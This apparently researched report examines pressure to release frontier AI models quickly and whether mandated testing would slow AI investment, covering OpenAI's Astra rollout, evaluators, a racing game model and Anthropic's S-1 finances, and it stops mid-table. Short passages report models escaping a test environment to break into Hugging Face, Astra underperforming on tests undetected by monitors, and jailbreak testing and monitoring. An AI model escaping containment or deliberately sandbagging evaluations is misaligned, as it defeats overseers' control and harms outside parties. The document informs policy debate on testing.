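# Pressure to release frontier AI models quickly, and whether required testing would slow AI investment

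## What a frontier release is, who tests it, and the claim in dispute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available when it is built. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They earn money from subscriptions and from software firms that pay for each use. A stronger model can win customers from rivals, which gives companies a reason to release it early. The same models can help someone break into a computer network or work toward a biological weapon, and governments have begun to ask for time to test them before release. Opponents of required testing say the delay would hurt an investment boom that supports share prices and economic growth.

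### From the end of training to general availability

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company's GPT-6 Astra, launched in September 2026, is a convenient example of all three stages. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI trained it at a site in Texas on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing.

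The first people to use a new model are normally the developer's own staff, who have it write code and run experiments. This is called internal deployment, and it carries its own risks. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from their sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. Before staff could use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, it had to pass tests of its alignment, meaning whether it stays within what its developer and users intend. Most staff could use it as a coding agent only after a further period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. Software monitored its actions and paged people who could stop a job.

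Checks at this stage can be quick. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, a 24-hour alignment review before using it more widely inside the company as an agent. The most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

The dangerous-capability tests come next and overlap with internal use. In one test, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of its usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours, bringing the running time for one target to 41 hours, not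 including the time to write up the result.

Good tests also become less reliable as their material enters training data. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public set of known software flaws, but OpenAI thought the score was inflated because the model's training data included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and got in using a different one it had memorized from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a new version from flaws made public after Astra's training data ended.

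OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that by 18 August the company had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach "Critical", the top level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Further tests confirmed that it did, and OpenAI gave Astra that rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

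In response to a rating like that, engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests, test it with prompts designed to get around the refusals (jailbreaks), and fix the weaknesses they find. For Astra, OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions while customers use it and intervenes when it detects severe misbehavior. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the version OpenAI runs during training adds about 20% to computing costs.

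Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, only the company then decides whether to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September as a limited preview, a release to a small group of chosen customers. These were businesses, which got the model first so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and outside developers "in the coming days". That last step is general availability, when any paying customer can use the model, and most of the revenue depends on it.

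In June 2026, Anthropic instead released one set of model weights (the numbers that training produces) in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners who defend important software. Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters that pass risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described. The filters also redirect some harmless scientific requests. Anthropic wrote in the two models' system card that it had prioritized broad coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and would make the filters more precise later. A developer can therefore release a model sooner by using cruder safeguards, but those safeguards also restrict some legitimate users.

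### What the testers look for

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation of the public; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The harms it covers are large, such as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. For manipulation, the company thinks monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand.

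The thresholds usually depend on how much help a model gives, and to whom. Anthropic has two for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training make and use a known weapon. It crosses the second if it could substitute for the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to create a new one. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the first threshold. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

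More testing time would not always remove that kind of doubt. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. Models can also underperform on tests on purpose. Astra could do this without the monitors noticing when researchers told it to. A review can find a danger or make one look less likely, but it can't certify that a model is safe.

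### Who does the testing

The developer does most of the testing of a frontier model. Anthropic ran the majority of its tests of Mythos 5 in-house, and nobody else has the same access to the model or as much computing power to test it. The developer also gains from an early launch, which is the standard argument for bringing in outside testers.

In the United States, the official tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can see what the model can do without them. Some of the work can take place in classified settings. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and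 Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Mythos 5, but Anthropic declined to give it the next version, Mythos 5.1, before release. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relayed this account from the Financial Times and noted that neither side had said the relationship was over. The institute could not require Anthropic to provide the model.

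Private evaluators do the rest of the testing. METR, a research nonprofit, checked whether Mythos 5 could take over the work of AI researchers and agreed with Anthropic that it could not. Astra solved 86 of the 226 hacking challenges set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's previous model solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break a hardened operating system within 12 hours. The targets and set-ups differed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but each alone would give a different impression of the model's hacking ability. In November 2026 OpenAI brought METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

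According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some private evaluators say they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. They often share one connection to the model, with a cap on use that rules out large tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed the short testing periods to the voluntary arrangement with developers: "you have to stay on their good side." A few days of capped access is very little compared with the 41 hours that Astra needed for one browser.

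### The investment cycle

The economic side of the dispute concerns a loop between investment and revenue. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer takes in $1 billion in a month, which gives it a run-rate revenue (one month scaled up to a year) of $12 billion. Investors expect the next model to double that, so they put in $20 billion. The developer uses the money to rent a new data center, whose owner borrows to buy chips and power equipment. Spending on such long-lived assets is called capital expenditure. The developer then uses the new computing power to train the next model and run it for customers. If revenue rises to $2 billion a month, investors have a reason to invest again, and to invest more.

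If the new model is held back for a month, the developer loses at most the extra $1 billion it would have brought in that month. Most of the loss ends there if customers wait, but if they sign with a rival, it can last for years, and investors may offer less in the next funding round. Spending on the data center would respond more slowly, because its owner committed the money long before anyone knew the release date.

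### The claim in four premises

Written out, the argument against required testing runs like this:

1. Investment in AI drives economic growth and share prices.
2. That investment depends on frequent releases of stronger models.
3. Required testing would delay releases materially.
4. The delay would reduce investment.

The argument depends on all four premises. Someone can accept that AI spending supports the economy and still reject the conclusion, because they think the delay would be short or that investors would disregard it.

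Companies' behavior gives the second premise some surface support. Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. But a race for customers shows that each company fears falling behind the others, not that investors would withdraw if all of them slowed down together. A rule that held every developer back equally would leave their order unchanged. In practice, the effect might not be equal. Trevor Horwitz of the security firm TrustNet said in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* that large developers can absorb a review more easily than small ones. Foreign rivals might escape it altogether.

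The third premise depends heavily on what "materially" means. OpenAI voluntarily slowed Astra's release to add safety tests. If government testers work during weeks the developer would have spent on testing anyway, their review can delay the release by much less time than the review itself takes.

The best-known advocates of the claim are in and around the White House. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in November 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession, and Trump has called that investment a growth engine threatened by state regulation. Neither remark was specifically about testing. The part of the argument about delay comes from other sources, such as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, which predicted longer release cycles after OpenAI paused some training for safety reasons.

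OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, by contrast, called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment and for government help in "pacing the frontier". The think tank CNAS (2025) urged the White House to plan for mandatory testing in case voluntary testing proved inadequate. George Ng of the software company GGWP doubts that a short wait matters much to most customers. He told TechTarget that most businesses already have capable models for everyday work, though users in cybersecurity and defense might feel a delay more.

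A third group thinks the argument wrongly focuses on testing just before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, holds that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it then. Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* compares this to chip factories, which measure a wafer at every step instead of waiting to see whether the finished one fails. Such testing would cost money and require access to the models, but if it worked, it would leave less to do in the last weeks before launch and make the third premise much weaker.

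### Four kinds of obligation

"Required testing" can mean several things, and they affect a launch date very differently. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 1 April.

| Obligation | What it demands of the developer | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish | Make test methods or results public | None, if the report is ready |
| Review window | Give testers the model for a set period before release | None if 30 days start on 1 March; a slip to 1 May if they start on 1 April |
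| Waiting period | Hold the model for a fixed minimum time, whatever the tests show | A 60-day wait from 1 March moves it to 30 April |
| Power to block | Keep the model back if an authority objects | None without an objection; with one, no date at all |

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet publication duties under a California law and a European code of practice. The executive order Trump signed in June 2026 created a review window of up to 30 days, which developers may decline, and it rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The review carries no power to block a release, so if testers found problems, only the developer's own rules would prevent a launch. OpenAI's rules forbid deployment when the remaining risk is too high, but OpenAI's leadership decides when that is the case.

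Investors may care less about how long a delay lasts than about whether they can predict it. A company can plan around a 60-day wait for every model. Planning is harder when an authority might object to one model in ten and sets no deadline for resolving its objections, even if the average delay is shorter.

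## OpenAI's shortened safety tests, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, after evaluators had tested it for about six months. By April 2025, some evaluators had less than a week to test the company's new models. Both figures come from a Financial Times report, which City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* summarized. No US law set a minimum testing period in either year.

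OpenAI's long testing of GPT-4 doesn't seem to have put off investors. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in the company in January 2023, before GPT-4 was on sale. But waiting probably harmed OpenAI less than it would have a year later, because it had no close rival yet and ChatGPT, running on an older model, was already gaining users very quickly.

### One week for GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, on a date its leadership had set. Three people told the Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to meet that date by rushing a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The team finished the tests in a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

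A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, agreed that the schedule had been tight and said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. In Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, a company spokesperson admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

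OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes a much longer testing process, in which more than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to provoke harmful behavior, had access to successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. This is compatible with the Post's account, because the Post's sources were talking specifically about the catastrophic-risk tests. The outside testing also continued for weeks after the launch, although OpenAI held back the new voice mode until later that summer.

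The six-month and one-week testing periods covered different tests. OpenAI wrote its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so the tests that the team rushed for GPT-4o did not exist in that form when people were testing GPT-4. Testing time became much shorter, but nobody outside the company can say how much it fell for the same work.

If OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-4o as soon as its one-week safety test ended, a required 30-day review starting on the same day as that test would have delayed the launch by 23 days. Starting the review in early March, when outsiders first got a version of the model, would have added no delay. But the March version wasn't the finished model, and testers might have wanted to repeat some of their work on the final one.

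### Days instead of months

The Financial Times, citing eight people, reported on 11 April 2025 that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate recent OpenAI models, with fewer resources and less thorough tests than before, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should have become more cautious as its models improved. METR, a research nonprofit, tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month and also said its evaluation had taken relatively little time.

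When a reporter asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April. In it, OpenAI argued that new reasoning techniques let it improve models with less training, so releases came more often and testing had to keep up. Every model the framework covers gets automated tests, which OpenAI calls "scalable evaluations". OpenAI runs slower "deep dives", such as red-teaming by human experts or studies in a biology laboratory, when its Safety Advisory Group asks for them.

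Automation could explain some of the reduction in testing time, since a computer can run overnight a set of questions that would take a person weeks. It helps much less with laboratory studies, or with outside groups that need time to learn how a new model behaves. OpenAI also wrote in April 2025 that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. If that was right, short tests were less dangerous then than they would be for a model like Astra. But the company based this claim only on its own evaluations, which people were criticizing as not thorough enough.

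Other companies were also in a hurry. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, the document that describes its safety tests, several weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one in August. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card about three months after releasing the model. These delays are weaker evidence of haste than the accounts from OpenAI's testers, because a company may finish its tests on time and write them up late. Still, customers were using all three models before outsiders could read the test results.

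### The clause on rivals

The April 2025 framework also says that if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". The company would first have to confirm rigorously that the release had happened, and then judge that lowering its own requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's, and offer evidence that they were stricter.

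OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented this as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". There is a sensible argument for it. If an attacker can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience legitimate users.

Some critics nevertheless saw the change as a retreat. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, contrasted it with the earlier rule, under which OpenAI would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. The two rules are not exactly comparable, because OpenAI used to rate the risk that remained after safeguards, while it now first assesses what the model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough.

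Under the clause on rivals, OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, and the last condition compares its safeguards with the rival's. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy that condition with weak safeguards, and only its own judgment about overall risk would restrain it.

The clause was still in effect in September 2026. In May, OpenAI had called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document by 18 August. But when OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, it applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 version. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices. Constantin (2026), in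 *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded the team that applies the rules, which OpenAI denies.

### Why a careful company may still hurry

A company that takes its time puts itself at a disadvantage, because its rivals don't have to slow down. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. Their model describes a race to build the first transformative AI, where finishing first matters far more than in an ordinary product launch.

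In the model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions reduces a team's chance of winning. When *μ* is large, capability mostly determines the winner, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with an AI that works, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Here *e* stands for "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

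Armstrong and colleagues show that if no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, every team chooses a safety level of *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if the formula gives 1 or more. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In an example with the invented values *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.8, two companies, A and B, both start at complete safety. Each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If A cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more to A than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. A also runs a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut leaves A about 0.003 better off, so A makes it.

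B can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to cut a little further. They stop at *s* = 1/(0.8 × 2) = 0.625. At that point, winning with a working AI is less likely, so a further cut of 0.01 gains only 0.01 × 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.005, which equals the loss from the cut.

The table applies the same assumptions to several situations, including two with a legal minimum of 0.9.

| Situation | Safety of A / B | Chance that A wins | Risk of disaster | Payoff to A / B |
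|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take full care | 1 / 1 | 50% | 0% | 0.60 / 0.60 |
| A cuts, B doesn't | 0.9 / 1 | 60% | 6% | 0.62 / 0.51 |
| No rule, both settle | 0.625 / 0.625 | 50% | 37.5% | 0.38 / 0.38 |
| Rule binds both | 0.9 / 0.9 | 50% | 10% | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| Rule binds only A | 0.9 / 0.82 | 42% | 15% | 0.47 / 0.55 |

Without a rule, the companies end up with the same even odds they had at the start, a 37.5% risk of disaster, and a lower payoff each. A rule that binds both keeps the odds even and makes both better off. A company could therefore sincerely support such a rule while refusing to follow it alone. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a similar argument in an OpenAI post, which said that a lab holding back on its own can lose ground and proposed shared safety checks, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

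The last row, where the rule binds only A, bears on the worry about foreign rivals. A's chance of winning falls to 42%. But B also becomes more careful than it was without the rule, because it no longer has to keep up with a reckless competitor. The risk of disaster falls by more than half, and even A's payoff rises. This assumes that B knows about the rule and believes that A will obey it.

If the number of companies rises to five and the other numbers stay the same, safety falls to 0.25 and the risk of disaster rises to 75%. Less hostility increases safety a great deal, and two companies with an enmity of 0.5 would both choose complete safety.

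Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities can increase the danger. In the two-company example without a rule, the risk rises from 37.5% to 63% if each company knows its own capability, and to 59% if each also knows its rival's. A company that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety. AI developers publish their test scores and can use one another's products, so they know a good deal about how they compare.

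The model fits OpenAI's case only loosely. It assumes one race with one winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months, and the runner-up keeps many of its customers. A company that launches a system three weeks late can still earn most of the revenue from it. But the model also assumes that a disaster hurts the company that caused it as much as anyone else. If most of the harm from a badly tested system falls on other people, the temptation to hurry is stronger than these numbers suggest. Testing time is also only a rough measure of *s*, since a well-built system may be safe after a short test and a long test may miss a serious flaw.

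Another objection is to the score itself. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the paper, one commenter argued that teams would need some kinds of safety just to make an AI work well in the real world. If so, skipping precautions could slow a team down. Something like this happened to OpenAI in 2026, when one of its models broke into Hugging Face. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI wrote that the stricter security it then needed had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

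### The race to the top

Safety may also help a company compete for staff and customers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls this the "Race to the Top", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he explains it mainly through hiring. When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, a few job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the employers they turned down, and he writes that those employers almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

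Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also admits that his strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He has an interest in the argument because he also uses it to justify founding Anthropic.

OpenAI's history partly supports his view. Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch. Leike publicly complained that safety had lost out to new products, and joined Anthropic later that month. The April 2025 framework also shows OpenAI learning from other companies. OpenAI noted in the footnotes that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

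But OpenAI adopted those reports in the same month that its testers were complaining about having only days to test. A new kind of report delays a launch very little, so rivals can easily copy it. Longer testing is harder to copy because it delays a launch more, and there is no sign that competition for staff led to longer testing in 2024 or 2025.

A better example for Amodei came in the fall of 2026. Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and in November OpenAI began its own version with four outside groups. Anthropic's influence is hard to judge because the White House was also urging companies to take similar steps and OpenAI had to answer for the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's record is also mixed, since it declined to give the UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

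Customers probably put less pressure on companies to test carefully than staff do. They can compare two models' answers and prices in an afternoon, but they can't see how long anyone spent testing them. The public learned about GPT-4o's one-week test two months after the launch, and only because employees talked to a newspaper. If companies had to publish how long each group of testers had with the finished model, customers who cared about careful testing could use that information to choose between models. A company that had its figures ready would not have to delay a launch to publish them.

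## What Anthropic's 2026 prospectus shows about the value of a newer model

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. To do this, a US company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue if the statement misleads them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is therefore better evidence about money than most of what AI companies publish. It is weaker evidence of which risks worry the company most, because lawyers advise companies to list nearly every risk they can think of. In *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) counted about 94 pages of risks.

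The October version had full accounts only up to the end of June. Anthropic added the next three months in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 2 November.

### Revenue, costs and commitments

Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16,956 million, up from $11,555 million in the previous quarter and $1,382 million a year earlier, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Many accounts instead give the preliminary figures of $16.8 billion and 45% growth, which *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) reported in mid-October. In the table, the first quarter is the half-year total minus the second quarter.

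| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Operating expenses | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7bn | – | $6.4bn | −$1.7bn |
| April to June | $11.6bn | 144% | $10.6bn | +$1.0bn |
| July to September | $17.0bn | 47% | $17.5bn | −$0.6bn |

Expenses rose by $6.9 billion in the third quarter and revenue by $5.4 billion. Anthropic attributed its operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power on short-term contracts, which cost much more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through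 notes that convert into shares, and the recorded liability for those notes grew as the company's value rose.

Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing that it has signed $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It gave no total in October, when commentators added up the contracts and got roughly $800 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) noted another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments outside the total.

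At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and an available credit line. That would pay its expenses at the third-quarter rate for about two years, even if every customer left. It would cover only about a sixth of its commitments, which run over roughly two decades, so Anthropic is counting on future revenue for the rest.

The contracts add to the pressure for growth, because Anthropic owes most of the money whether or not customers like its next model. They also make it hard to cut spending if a release is late. One of the more flexible contracts, with SpaceX, costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Even that notice period is three times as long as a 30-day review.

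### What Anthropic told investors about rivals, safety and government

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) analyzes the October filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading, Anthropic's central plan is to use its models to help build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does, a position that Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race helps explain.

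Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to look like a normal company to investors. If so, the filing is a poor guide to how long Anthropic would hold back a model it had doubts about.

Anthropic listed regulation among its risks, as most companies do, but the government threat it tied most concretely to sales was a dispute over military use of its models, not testing. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow the military every lawful use of its models. The Pentagon then labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and the two sides are still in court. Anthropic warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or ask for extra contract protections. The dispute might make Anthropic unusable for anyone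 who works with the government, and customers can't easily plan around that.

### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

Anthropic's percentage growth slowed partly because it was growing from a larger base. To grow by 144% again in the third quarter, it would have had to add more than $16 billion of revenue. It added $5.4 billion, about a fifth less than the $6.8 billion it added in the second quarter.

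The monthly figures look worse, because growth appears to have slowed after July. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about 29% a month between the end of 2025 and the end of July 2026, from about $10.8 billion to $65 billion. 赵 relayed an estimate in *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”* that growth then fell to between 3.4% and 6.6% a month. Blodget (2026) also concluded in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that revenue barely grew between July and September.

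Mowshowitz's main explanation is that Anthropic's models had become less attractive compared with others, because people disliked Claude Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If this is right, it is good evidence for the value of a newer model, since Anthropic's growth would have collapsed within weeks of a rival pulling ahead.

It is hard to attribute much of this to Astra, which reached its first customers on 3 September, when two thirds of the quarter had passed. If July brought in $5.4 billion, a twelfth of the $65 billion run rate, August and September could have brought in $5.7 billion and $5.9 billion, in which case growth had faded before Astra came out. They could also have brought in $6.1 billion and $5.5 billion, in which case Anthropic was growing well until Astra arrived and then lost business. Anthropic's monthly accounts would show which happened, but the quarterly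 total is $17.0 billion in both cases.

There are several other explanations, and more than one of them may be true.

Some people think businesses use less AI in the summer. Spending by the heaviest AI spenders peaked in July in an index of more than 85,000 US businesses from Ramp, which handles company spending, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026). OpenAI's run rate at the end of September was about $50 billion, below the nearly $70 billion investors had guessed, according to 吕's *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售* (2026). Both facts suggest that something affected the whole market, but they would also fit a move to cheaper models, which reduces total spending even when usage grows. There was also no obvious summer lull in 2025, when Anthropic's revenue for July to September was higher than for the whole first half of the year.

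Fable 5's data-retention terms, which set what customer data Anthropic keeps and for how long, may have put off some businesses, a problem Anthropic discusses in the filing. A bank's lawyer might reject the model over these terms even if the bank's programmers thought it the best on the market. In that case, the lost sale would have little to do with the model's quality, and an earlier release wouldn't have helped.

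A shortage of computing power could have limited sales too. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid so much for short-term capacity if it had plenty of its own. But it also needs computers for training and research, so the $5.0 billion doesn't prove that paying customers were waiting.

Prices also fell. Anthropic estimated that price cuts "introduced as part of new model versions" and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back raises growth from 47% to roughly 52%, so these reductions explain only a small part of the slowdown. The price cuts do show that a new model can reduce revenue from existing work when customers pay less for the same work.

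By 11 November Anthropic had reported a run rate of $81 billion. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, called this a startling one-month surge and noted that Anthropic also warned of much slower growth ahead. An $81 billion run rate equals about $6.75 billion a month, compared with an average of $5.65 billion a month in the third quarter. Astra was still on sale in October, so the rebound is evidence against the idea that Astra had permanently taken Anthropic's customers. A summer lull or a temporary shortage of computers fits the rebound better, but improved products from Anthropic could also explain it.

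### How long a model stays ahead

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August, Opus 4.5 in November and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Each was the newest Opus model for two to four months. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable 5 followed before the end of October, roughly one new model every two months. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. It had GPT-5.6 ready in June 2026 and launched Astra in September. In 2025, Google took longer, about eight months, to follow Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro.

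So developers usually replace their own models after only a few months. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in early 2026 that OpenAI's gross profit on GPT-5 over such a period was less than what it had spent on research and development in the months before the launch. GPT-5 could still be a good investment, because the same research also goes into later models, and customers who came for GPT-5 may stay for its successors. But the estimate suggests that a developer has little time to spare if it expects each model to pay for itself.

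Customers may stay with a company after its model loses the lead, but the evidence on switching is mixed. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. These customers can send their next request to another company without waiting for a subscription to end. Market positions have also changed quickly. According to Ramp's figures, Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April 2026.

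On the other hand, Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. This measure compares a group of customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, including any customers who have left, so the group was spending about nine times as much as before. Few companies have a figure that high. But because the measure covers a full year, it would hardly show the loss if a customer multiplied its spending by ten and then moved a tenth of its work to OpenAI in September.

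Many customers who leave may want a lower price. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". He thought some open-source models were as good and cost less. A developer can't win back such customers just by releasing a stronger model a month sooner; it has to offer a cheaper one. A safety review would matter to these customers only if it also delayed the cheap models.

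### What a month's delay does to one model

Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on a model and releases it on schedule. The model brings in an extra $2.25 billion a month, and the computers that run it cost $1.25 billion a month. (The computing cost matches Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, and the other numbers are invented.) That leaves $1 billion a month, so the developer recovers the development cost in four months. Six months after launch, a rival's better model takes over the market and the extra revenue stops, leaving the developer with a $2 billion profit.

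Now a review delays the launch. In the table, "busy" computers cover their cost with other work until the launch, while "idle" ones earn nothing.

| What happens | Months on sale | Profit after development cost |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 6 | $2.0bn |
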